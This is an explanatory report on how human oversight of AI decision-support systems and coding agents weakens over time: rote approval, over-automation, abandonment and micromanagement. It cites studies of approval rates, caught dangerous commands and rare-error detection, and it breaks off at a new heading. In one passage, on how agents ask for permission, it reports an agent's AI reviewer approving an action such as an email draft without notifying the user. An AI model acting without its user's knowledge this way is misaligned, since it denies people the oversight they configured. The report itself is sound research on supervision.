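# How people's use of AI decision-support systems changes over time: over-automation, disengagement and how to detect them

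## What counts as a harmful change in how people use a decision-support system?

A decision-support system is software that offers advice, such as a recommendation, ranking or score, and leaves the decision to a person, who may accept, change or reject the advice. Companies, hospitals and public agencies have used such systems for decades. Some apply fixed rules, others use statistical models, and many of the newest use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The person is there to supply judgement the software lacks and to stop its mistakes. But the way people use a system usually changes over time. After some months they may stop examining its advice, stop using it, or start supervising its every step. Such a change may be a failure of judgement or a reasonable response to what they have learned about the system, and an observer may not be able to tell which.

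Three examples show the range of decision-support systems. A court risk score uses facts such as a defendant's age and past convictions to estimate how likely the defendant is to miss a hearing or commit another offence. A judge reads the score and decides whether to release the defendant before trial. A hospital alert warns a doctor that a prescription may react badly with another drug the patient takes, and the doctor changes the order or closes the alert. A coding agent is an AI program that writes and runs software for a developer. In March 2026, Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asked the developer's permission by default before every file it wrote and every command it ran, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

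The examples differ in how soon anyone finds out that the advice was wrong. A developer can often find out by running the code. A doctor may find out in days, or never, if the patient's symptoms have several possible causes. It is even harder for the judge, because a score of 30% is neither right nor wrong about one defendant, and a defendant who waits in jail has no chance to show that release would have been safe. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), a paper on everyday chatbot use, points out that a chatbot user can quickly look a fact up elsewhere, whereas in many decision-support settings nobody can independently verify the advice at the moment of decision.

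### Misuse, disuse and the two kinds of error

Much of the vocabulary comes from research on cockpits and control rooms. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley defined the use of automation as "the voluntary activation or disengagement of automation by human operators". Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty followed a faulty navigation system off course for about a day, until the ship ran aground. Disuse is neglect or underuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected the automatic controllers installed in their plants. Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects human performance. It can promote both misuse and disuse, so designers or managers may have caused an operator's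 bad habits.

This scheme suits a machine that an operator switches on and off. A decision-support system usually stays on, and its user decides whether to follow each recommendation, so later researchers apply the distinction case by case. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, equate misuse with over-reliance and disuse with under-reliance. They treat over-reliance as a behaviour rather than a feeling, so a programmer who accepts code with a security hole has over-relied even if she has never much trusted the tool. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental papers, define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Each recommendation therefore has four possible outcomes.

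| | The person accepts | The person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| The advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Correct rejection (a catch) |

Ibrahim and colleagues cite an example in which lawyers filed a court brief with six citations, produced by a language model, to cases that did not exist. These lawyers belong in the lower left cell.

The table does not show what the person would have decided without the advice. A judge who has already decided on detention and then sees a high risk score accepts the score without having relied on it. To address this, most experiments collect one decision before the advice and another after it, as 20 of the 22 papers in Raees and Papangelis did. Specialised measures of reliance build on the comparison between the two decisions.

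### Two reviewers with the same acceptance rate

The easiest thing to measure is the acceptance rate, the share of a system's recommendations that users accept. Its complement, the override rate, is the share they change or reject. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support in industrial tasks, observes that researchers who work on classifiers and detection systems commonly use the acceptance rate to measure reliance. But neither rate reflects whether the recommendations were good.

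Suppose that two reviewers each see 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and that each reviewer rejects 50.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 45 | 5 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 55 | 95 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 5 | 45 |
| Right recommendations accepted | 895 | 855 |
| Acceptance rate | 95% | 95% |
| Catch rate | 45% | 5% |

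The catch rate is the share of the system's wrong recommendations that the person stops. Reviewer A stops 45 of the 100 wrong recommendations and reviewer B stops 5, even though their acceptance rates are the same. Reviewer B does no better than chance, since someone who rejected 50 of the 1,000 recommendations at random would also stop 5 wrong ones on average.

For simplicity, assume every decision is a yes or a no, so rejecting wrong advice always produces the right decision. Reviewer A then makes 940 right decisions and reviewer B makes 860. The system alone would have made 900, so employing reviewer B costs a salary and makes the outcome worse.

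The same arithmetic applies to one person over time. A reviewer could start the year performing like A and end it performing like B with no change in the acceptance rate. The rate can also change even if the reviewer remains just as watchful. Suppose an update cuts the number of wrong recommendations from 100 to 20, and reviewer A still catches 45% of them and rejects about five right ones. A's rejections fall from 50 to about 14, and the acceptance rate rises from 95% to nearly 99%.

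### The forms that harmful change takes

Over-automation means leaving decisions that still need human judgement to the system, so that people stop exercising that judgement. Handing over decisions that don't need it is ordinary automation. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people who discussed the truth of news stories with a chatbot over four weeks. Fourteen of them, or 21%, moved from working out the answer themselves to accepting the chatbot's guidance. One participant, who had reported improving at the start, said in week four that the chatbot had checked the stories and "I was fairly passive in this process". The group is small and the evidence is their own descriptions, but the change counts as over-automation because the exercise was meant to sharpen the judgement they had stopped using.

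In disengagement, the person still formally makes the decision but doesn't think about the case. (Parasuraman and Riley used the word for switching a machine off.) One of its three forms is rote acceptance, which means approving recommendations by habit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue" among developers, who after many clicks on the approve button stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts, but that number alone proves little, because most commands are probably safe. The company also hired 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, swapped one prompt for a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands. This figure measures directly how often people catch a dangerous command, but it may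 overstate the inattention of developers at work, since the testers were in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk and Anthropic published the result to support replacing manual approval with an automatic check. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that the agent proposed, which suggests they were still judging some of its work.

People can dismiss a system's advice out of habit, just as they can accept it out of habit. In an invented example, a hospital alert is designed to detect a condition that one patient in 100 has. It fires for 90% of patients with the condition and, falsely, for 10% of those without it. Among 1,000 patients, it fires correctly 9 times and falsely 99 times. A doctor who closes every alert unread is right 11 times out of 12, but misses the nine patients whom it correctly flagged. Parasuraman and Riley raised this problem when they wrote that designers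 often ignore the base rate, meaning how common the condition is, when setting an alarm's sensitivity.

The third form, mechanical control of each step, looks like diligence. For example, a developer might make the same kinds of corrections to the layout and variable names in every file the agent proposes, but never ask whether the change should be made at all. The developer's override rate would be high, even though the catch rate might be close to zero.

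Abandonment occurs when people return to their earlier way of deciding while the system is still in place. For example, a judge may still receive a risk score with each file but go back to reading only the file. *Verification Without Distrust* cites research on algorithm aversion, in which people stop using an algorithm's recommendations after seeing it fail, even when it outperforms the human alternative. Unlike someone who routinely dismisses the advice, a person who has abandoned the system may be thinking hard about every case without using the advice.

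Micromanagement means approving, correcting or overruling so many of a system's steps that the effort outweighs the benefit. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, shows some of that effort. The agent took about eight actions per instruction when users made more than 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the work, and about 16 when the agent made more than 80% of the decisions about what to do. A low count doesn't prove micromanagement, because harder or riskier jobs may well call for closer control. The figures also don't measure the benefit of closer control, which is the errors it prevented.

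Over-automation and rote acceptance are easy to confuse because both count as misuse in the 1997 scheme, but they call for different remedies. A firm that lets its coding agent run without approvals has changed who decides, and could reverse that by requiring approvals again. In rote acceptance, a person still signs off on every step as the official procedure requires, and only a test of attention would reveal that they barely review what they approve. Micromanagement has no obvious place in the scheme, because the person neither relies on the system too much nor leaves it unused.

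### Drift and learning

Drift in use is a lasting change in how a person or group uses a system, made without anyone deciding on it. For example, the doctors on a ward may, one by one, start closing an alert without reading it. If a hospital committee reviewed the alert and switched it off, that would be a policy rather than drift. Learning is a change that follows evidence about how well the system performs. A doctor who has looked into several hundred alerts of one type and found them all trivial has reason to spend less time on the next one.

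Whether a fall in checking does harm depends on how often the system errs, how much damage an error does and how much effort checking takes. Roughly, a check is worth making when the loss it can be expected to prevent outweighs the effort. A developer may be acting sensibly if she only glances at small edits that she can undo in a minute, but it would be unwise to treat a command that deletes a customer database the same way, even if the agent is wrong equally rarely in both cases. Drift is not always harmful, since a habit that nobody chose can happen to be the right one. Learning can also go wrong when the record it is based on is short or comes from easier cases.

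Automation researchers use an older term, complacency, for checking too little, but deciding what counts as too little requires a standard. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Checking the automation then takes attention away from other tasks, so some neglect may be correct. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* proposed a standard for a flight simulation with one automated task. Its model assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention and treated the one with the lowest penalty as optimal. Participants with constantly reliable automation monitored inefficiently by this standard, but they became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with growing complacency. The optimum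 was the same however reliable the automation was. This is only one model of one task, but it is evidence against the assumption that a good record always justifies checking a system less.

It can be hard to tell whether a change in real use is harmful. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that between August and December, interventions by the company's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per Claude Code session, while the agent's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled. Much of this change was probably learning, but the figures do not show whether the interventions that disappeared were the unnecessary ones.

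An experiment can settle more, because the experimenter controls the quality of the advice. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people answered questions about videos with an AI assistant that was helpful in one round and deceptive in a later one. Over three rounds, the number who asked the assistant without watching the relevant part rose by 15% for short videos and 17% for long ones. A minority noticed the deception and learned from it. For short videos, people checked the assistant's answer against the video in 7.9% of cases with the helpful assistant and 15.7% with the deceptive one. Across the whole group, direct reliance on the assistant still grew, although the deceptive round had given people reason to be more cautious.

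### The person, the product or the mix of users

Drift and learning are both changes in people. Much of the evidence on long-term use comes from system records, which can also change for two other reasons.

A change in the product can look like a change in how people use it. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began starting new Claude Code sessions on several plans in a mode where an automatic check, instead of the user, reviews each action. Manual approvals would drop from that day even if every developer stayed as careful as before. Other product changes are harder to see. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that Claude, when set to require approval, sometimes let an AI reviewer approve an action without notifying the user. In one instance, it created an email draft this way. A researcher who attributed such approvals to the user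 would have recorded a more permissive user. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. If so, some of what looks like users' growing trust may result from the developer's design decisions.

The other reason is a change in the mix of users or of their work. Suppose that experienced developers reject 4% of an agent's commands, newcomers reject 10%, and the two groups are equally active. The overall override rate is 7%. A year later, newcomers account for 80% of the activity, and everyone has become a little laxer, so the rates are now 3% and 9%. The overall rate has risen to 7.8%, which looks like more checking even though everyone checks less.

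Shifts of this size do happen. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and Anthropic says it cannot measure changes in user behaviour, task difficulty and the product separately. The work also changed, with the share of sessions spent fixing broken code falling from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, according to Anthropic. Managers, salespeople and lawyers were among the fastest-growing groups of users from outside software.

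*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year. Their average self-rated dependence on AI rose from 6.01 to 6.87, while both their positive and negative attitudes toward AI weakened. Because the study followed the same people throughout, newcomers cannot explain the rise. Better products could, since AI tools improved a great deal within the year and people may have had good reason to use them more. The ratings are also self-reported, and someone who feels dependent on a system may still be catching its mistakes.

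## Do people check less as they gain experience?

On average, people check a system less as they get used to it, both in experiments and, as far as the records show, at work. But individuals differ a great deal, and checking less is sometimes the better choice. In many experiments, people use an unfamiliar program for less than an hour, and *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that a single session cannot establish whether an effect lasts. Records of real work cover months, but they rarely show which advice was wrong.

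### An experiment in which checking less paid

Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, gave 41 university students two tasks at once in a simulated drone flight. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a cross-hair and reported whether a person appeared in any of four photographs. The tasks were on separate screens, and switching between them took half a second. An automated aid sounded an alarm if it detected a person in the photographs. Students could act on the aid's result without looking at the photographs, or switch screens to check.

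Each student did 100 ten-second trials, about 17 minutes of work, with a break halfway. The aid was right in 80 of the trials.

| | Person in the photographs | Nobody in the photographs |
|---|---|---|
| The aid sounds an alarm | 21 trials | 9 trials |
| The aid stays silent | 11 trials | 59 trials |

An alarm was therefore correct 70% of the time, and the absence of an alarm was correct 84% of the time. The students were not told these rates, but they could estimate them from the feedback they received on their performance after every trial.

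The students checked less as the session went on. The table gives averages for each quarter of the experiment. The maximum score per quarter was 125 for detecting people and 250 for tracking the circle.

| Trials | Followed alarms without checking | Trusted silence without checking | Detection score | Tracking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 29% | 44% | 102 | 156 |
| 26–50 | 42% | 57% | 99 | 182 |
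| 51–75 | 53% | 63% | 100 | 200 |
| 76–100 | 54% | 65% | 99 | 202 |

Detection hardly suffered and tracking improved by almost a third, so the students earned more points by checking less. The scoring rules help explain this. Each trial offered up to 5 points for detection and up to 10 for tracking. Reporting a person at every alarm without looking earned an average of 3.5 detection points, and doing nothing when there was no alarm earned about 4.2. A perfect check could add at most 1.5 points when there was an alarm and 0.8 without one, and students weren't steering while they looked at photographs. Between the first and last quarters, the average tracking score rose by nearly two points per trial. The experiment had no comparison group that kept checking, and some of that gain probably came from practice with the joystick.

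The conclusion depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. Missing a person and making a false report each reduced the detection score for that trial to zero. Someone who never checked when the aid was silent would miss all 11 people the aid had missed. With a penalty of 50 points per miss, they would have lost almost 8 points per trial on average, and checking would have been well worth the lost tracking time.

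Few students behaved like the average. By the last quarter, 20 of the 41 trusted silence without checking more than 90% of the time, up from 8 at the start. The number who followed alarms without checking that often rose from 4 to about 16, but about as many still did so less than 10% of the time. A supervisor who saw only the average of 54% could mistake the students for a moderately careful group, when most had settled on one extreme or the other. More students came to trust silence than alarms, and silence was the more accurate signal, so the change looks more like learning than carelessness.

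These students could learn because they got feedback within seconds. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without it. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, discussed five of them with a chatbot and then gave a final answer. Some had a chatbot that argued for the right answer in the first four conversations, and others had one that always argued for the wrong answer. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the accurate chatbot 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they went along with the accurate chatbot 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48% of the time, which was not a reliable difference. A judge reading risk scores is more like the participants without feedback than the students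 flying the drone.

### Approvals and interruptions among coding-agent users

The largest body of data on longer use comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking first, in about 20% of their sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had reached 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with about ten sessions stopped it in 5% of turns (a turn is the work that follows one instruction), while more experienced users did so in around 9%.

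Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users who approve every action have little need to interrupt, because they can refuse an action when the agent asks. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, perhaps with a better sense of when to look. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which fits this interpretation.

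These figures are also compatible with less supervision. Some interruptions have little to do with catching errors. Users made 17% of them because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because they already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Part of the rise in auto-approval may simply reflect people changing a default setting they never liked.

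Counting interruptions per turn can hide a fall in supervision if turns get longer. In its June 2026 study, Anthropic found that each instruction set off about five actions when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and 12 when the user seemed to be an expert. Task expertise is different from experience with Claude Code, but suppose turns grew by the same proportion as people gained experience with the tool. If interruptions then rose from five to nine per 100 turns, they would fall from 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions.

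The comparison also involves different kinds of people. The study covered users who had signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by its publication in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to let the agent run from the start. Deciding between the two readings would require the catch rate at each level of experience, which neither approvals nor interruptions measure.

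*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, who had used coding agents for a median of 12 months. Those who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve more of the remaining requests without close review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards, such as restricting the agent's access. The survey therefore gives little sign that people are aiming their supervision better. If they were, those who give an agent more freedom should make up for it elsewhere, for example by looking harder at the risky requests that remain.

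Developers who reviewed the agent's code carefully did not always review its actions carefully. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be chance. An action such as deleting data may leave no trace in the finished code, so reviewing the code may not reveal it. Developers did adjust somewhat for risk. 21% often approved requests to read passwords or other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36% for requests to use the internet or outside tools.

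Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked directly about change over time in *Let the Agent Do It?*. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered the questions on permissions. Of these, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. Many people may therefore be checking less overall while still trying to check what matters. The survey answers don't show whether they succeed, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that people understate how careless they have become.

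The trend may not hold for every product. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), a report on chatbot conversations and other uses of Anthropic's models, compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The more experienced users were less likely to hand over a whole task with a bare instruction and more likely to work back and forth with the chatbot. Their conversations were also about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, or 3 to 4 points after adjusting for the type of task and other differences. Here too, early adopters may have differed from later users from the start, and those who got poor results may have left. People who work back and forth with the chatbot also may not be checking its output, since someone can ask for ten revisions without verifying any of them.

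### How often people stop a dangerous command

Anthropic's August 2026 figures are a closer measure of whether people pay attention to the right things. People approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans, which fits the way they divide the work. In a typical session, according to Anthropic's June study, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of those about how to do it. A developer knows what she wants built, so she can judge a plan quickly, but she may need some effort just to understand a command.

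However, neither rate measures how often people catch the agent's mistakes, and people often reject a plan just to ask for a different one. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier approval rate of 93% from Anthropic. A rise from 93% to 97% means that rejections more than halved, from 7% to 3%, but this may be because the agent proposed fewer bad commands.

In Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, the catch rate for planted dangerous commands was 13.6% overall. It was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. A research vendor recruited the testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Approving a planted command did no damage, since only the text on the screen had changed.

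The fall from 17% to 5% may not mean that people lost concentration, because each tester saw only one planted command and the two figures therefore describe different people. Someone who clicks quickly gets through more prompts and is more likely to be among those who have seen 50. Anthropic also doesn't say that the position of the planted command was random, and if it wasn't, the early and late groups may have differed in other ways.

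A change in the mix of testers can lower the catch rate even if nobody's attention changes. Suppose careful testers always catch 20% of dangerous commands and hasty testers always catch 4%. If careful testers make up 80% of the early group but only 5% of the late group, the catch rate falls from about 17% to about 5%. Only a shift this large would explain the whole observed drop, so some of it is probably a real loss of attention.

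The starting level matters at least as much as the fall. Even early in a session, about five in six testers approved a command that the researchers considered clearly dangerous, and these testers had not spent months growing used to the agent on their own projects. They may have been careless because nothing of their own was at risk, but knowing they were in a study may have made them more careful. A replication by researchers who don't sell an AI product would be valuable, because Anthropic has an interest in the result. For now, the result is good evidence that repeated prompts are a weak safeguard under these conditions, but much weaker evidence about what happens to one developer over a year.

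### Do long experiments produce the decline they measure?

In many experiments on AI advice, participants make between 20 and 50 very similar decisions in one sitting. Zhang, Tong and colleagues, in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (2023), suggested that this repetition may make people complacent. Bored or tired participants could start accepting whatever the system recommends, even if they would be more careful at work, where decisions are more varied and spread out. The same concern applies to the 100 trials in the drone experiment and to a testing session with more than 50 permission prompts.

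Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with 47 people. Each participant read 50 short biographies and chose each person's occupation from a list of five, with a statistical model's prediction shown above the text. The biographies came in ten blocks of five, with exactly one wrong prediction per block, so that the researchers could track over-reliance as the task went on. One group did all ten blocks in a single session, and the other waited at least an hour between blocks. In half the conditions, highlighted words explained the prediction.

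Over-reliance rose during the single long session. On the fitted trend line, the share of people who accepted the wrong prediction went from about 47% in the first block to 60% in the last. If the length of the session caused the rise, it should have disappeared when people worked in short sessions. The rise did disappear among people who saw no explanations, whose over-reliance fell slightly, from about 56% to 51%. But among people who saw explanations, over-reliance rose as steeply as in the long session, from about 58% to 71%.

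With only about a dozen people in each of the four groups, such differences could easily be noise. The short sessions may also have given participants little relief, since they complained about how many there were. The experiment therefore left open whether long sessions cause over-reliance. *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (Zhang, 2025) later concluded that people are particularly prone to over-rely on an AI system after repeated interactions with it, but this conclusion doesn't show whether long sessions are the cause.

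Participants in the study by Jones and colleagues received advice on only five questions. Their reliance was high in the early conversations and fell only when they saw evidence that the chatbot was wrong. Over-reliance therefore does not require a long, tiring series of tasks, though a long series could still make it worse.

Fewer studies run beyond a single session. *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, a 2025 doctoral thesis from Eindhoven, includes a delivery-planning experiment with four sessions over two weeks and interviews with logistics staff who had used an AI planning tool for several years. In both, people grew more tolerant of a system's errors as they became more familiar with it, which may not always be appropriate, according to the thesis. The finding suggests that changes in how people treat a system can last beyond a single session, although tolerating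 errors is different from failing to notice them.

The best test of the objection so far comes from public software projects, where an AI agent can submit a pull request (a proposed change to the code) that a person reviews before it becomes part of the project. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such requests, with 11,429 reviews in total over seven months. These reviewers were doing real work, spread over weeks or months, and the changes they reviewed differed from one another.

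The reviewers still became more lenient. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of each reviewer's record to 36.8% in the later part. Approvals became more frequent for 52% of reviewers, became less frequent for 28%, and did not change for the rest. Sorting all the reviews by the reviewer's experience gives a larger rise, from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last, though prolific reviewers may account for more of the later reviews. The average number of comments on specific lines of code also fell by 22% between the first and last tenths, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

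Yu and colleagues looked for other explanations. The requests did not get smaller, so easier work is an unlikely cause. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, which is some evidence against improved agents as the explanation. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate.

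Yu and colleagues consider habit under a growing workload the most likely explanation. They argue that a reviewer who trusted the agent for good reason would approve more but inspect just as thoroughly, so they interpret the drop in comments as a drop in effort. But an improvement in the agents would also raise approvals and reduce comments, because even a thorough reviewer has less to comment on when the code is better. All four of the main agents received updates during 2025, and the study did not measure code quality. The median wait for a review also grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but this probably reflects a longer queue rather than slower reading.

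The pull-request study counts against the strong form of the objection, which is that people become more accepting only during long runs of identical laboratory tasks. Its reviewers were not doing such tasks, yet they also approved more over time. The study doesn't show that their judgement got worse, because nobody knows how many of the extra approvals were mistakes. The drone experiment had correct answers to check decisions against, but it lasted only 17 minutes, compared with seven months for the pull-request study.

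The objection is also stronger for some jobs than others. A judge may see a risk score a few times a day, each time with a different defendant, which is very unlike making 50 quick classifications in a row. But a developer who faces dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day does make a long series of similar decisions.

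## Why do people stop checking a system that is usually right?

Most checks of a good system find nothing, and every check takes time, so people may sensibly check less. They may also check less because their experience makes the system look better than it is, because their attention fades during repetitive work, or because their employer gives them little reason to object.

### What a check is worth

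A check is worth making when

e × d × L > c

Here e is the chance that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that the check finds the error, L is the loss the error would cause, and c is the cost of the check.

Suppose a clerk's check costs $2 of working time and finds 60% of errors, and each error that gets through costs $200. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, a check saves 0.05 × 0.6 × $200 = $6 on average, three times its cost. If 1% are wrong, it saves only $1.20, and the clerk should stop checking. The check breaks even at an error rate of about 1.7%. If each missed error cost $2,000, the check would be worth making even at 1%.

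People also choose how thoroughly to check. In the formal model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a light check catches obvious errors, while deeper checks, such as redoing the calculation or asking an expert, take increasing effort. As a system improves, a person might reasonably do only the light check.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates how long a worker should spend checking an AI's draft, assuming that each minute of checking has the same chance of revealing a remaining error. In its example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it creates ten hours of later work. Checking takes more time than it saves if fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. Above that rate, the best checking time rises with the logarithm of the error rate. It is about four minutes per draft if 2% of drafts are wrong and about nine if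 5% are.

A worker who follows this rule lets errors through in 0.85% of drafts in both cases. The better system saves time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate. The worker's catch rate falls from 83% to 58%, even though they checked for the right amount of time throughout, so a falling catch rate doesn't prove that someone has become careless. These figures depend on an assumption about how people find errors. Under other assumptions, the share that gets through differs somewhat between the two cases.

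Underestimating the error rate can lose a worker more time than overestimating it. If more than about 8.5% of drafts are wrong, a worker who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes per draft at first but loses 33.5 minutes overall, because more errors get through. A worker who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are loses only about seven minutes. It also takes a lot of evidence to justify stopping checks altogether. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, the worker would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

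*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which participants engaged more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more salient. The students in the drone experiment also earned more points as they checked less. Some of the decline in checking is therefore probably sensible. But how well people judge when to check depends on how accurately they estimate how often the system errs.

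Lijo tested how a wrong estimate of the error rate affects checking, using a language model as the reviewer. When the instructions put the error rate at a tenth of its true level, the model checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. This is weak evidence about people, but it shows that a false belief about the error rate can be enough to make a reviewer check less.

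### How checking less makes a system look better

People can form such a belief from their own experience. Suppose 4% of a system's recommendations are wrong and a check finds 60% of the errors. Someone who checks every recommendation finds an error in 2.4% of uses. Someone who checks one in ten finds an error in 0.24% of uses. The system looks ten times better to the second person, although its error rate is the same for both.

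In this example, a check costs $2, a missed error costs $200, and each check is worth $4.80. A person who judges by the errors found per use would value a check at 0.0024 × $200 = $0.48, which is less than it costs, and might stop checking altogether. Checking less also lowers the number of errors found per use, so each reduction makes the next one look more reasonable.

This misleads only people who count errors per use. Both people find errors in 2.4% of their checks, but to calculate that rate, a person has to remember how many checks they made as well as how many errors they found.

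Even someone who accurately counts the errors they find has less evidence about the system once they check it less often. Over 100 uses, a person who checks every output has about a 9% chance of finding no errors, while a person who checks only ten has a 78% chance of finding none and could easily conclude that the system doesn't make mistakes.

Missing feedback can contribute to the decline only after something else has reduced checking, because a person who checks everything sees how accurate the system is. Missing feedback also matters less when errors are obvious without checking, as when faulty code crashes. When they aren't, people may have almost nothing to learn from, like the participants in the experiment by Jones and colleagues who never saw the correct answers. Rejecting advice can also keep people from finding out whether it was right, which helps explain why some abandon good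 systems.

### Fading attention

So far, the person has made fewer checks. People may also keep checking but notice less, which lowers d in the formula.

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this problem at the request of the Royal Air Force. His subjects spent two hours watching a simulated radar display, in which a pointer moved around a clock face in small steps. They had to report when it occasionally made a double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then declined more gradually. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance could reduce or eliminate the decline. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect.

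Long sessions don't always have this effect. In a later experiment, 48 men watched a simulated air traffic control display for two hours. Those watching 16 symbols took longer and longer to notice signals, but those watching four or eight did not slow down. The demands of the task seem to matter as well as its length.

### Rare errors

A good system also makes its reviewer's task harder because there are so few errors to find. In a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching for targets in cluttered displays missed 7% of them when half the displays contained a target, but 30% when only 1% did.

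In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) repeated the test with 20 people, who looked for a tool among pictures of other objects. Misses rose from 10% when a tool appeared in half the displays to 31% when it appeared in 2%. Half the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer. With corrections counted, their misses were 4% and 10%, a difference that could be due to chance. Many of the misses were therefore slips, in which people had seen the tool but had already given the usual answer. A developer may likewise recognise a dangerous command just after approving it, when it may be too late to undo.

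Such slips are more likely in fast work. Participants answered in less than three seconds on average, whereas radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, so Fleck and Mitroff doubted that slips explain missed tumours. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites research in which trained radiologists and airport screeners also missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, so other causes must contribute.

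*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to test whether people miss rare targets because they become worse at telling targets from clutter or because they require stronger evidence before reporting one. Rarity had no reliable effect on how well people told targets from clutter, but it raised the amount of evidence they required by about 1.8 standard deviations. Small studies found the largest effects, so the true figure may be lower.

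Demanding more evidence can be sensible when errors are rare. If 1% of cases contain an error and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, a reviewer should report an error only when the evidence is at least 99 times as likely with an error as without one. But if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, this offsets the rarity, and the reviewer should report an error whenever the evidence favours one at all. Reviewers who demand more evidence because errors are rare are therefore making a mistake if misses are harmful enough.

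The frequency of each type of error may matter more than the overall error rate. Players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, though players also had less practice at recognising the rarest items. Similarly, if a coding agent often made small mistakes but almost never tried to delete important data, its users could get used to catching the small mistakes and still miss an attempted deletion.

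People may miss rare targets partly because their attention fades. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people looked for a T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, participants said whether they had been thinking about the task or something else. They missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity.

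Dewis and colleagues do not conclude that mind wandering is the whole explanation, partly because statistical models that included a direct effect of rarity often fitted the data almost as well. They also measured mind wandering rather than causing it, so it may partly be a sign of something else, such as tiredness.

### Familiar warnings

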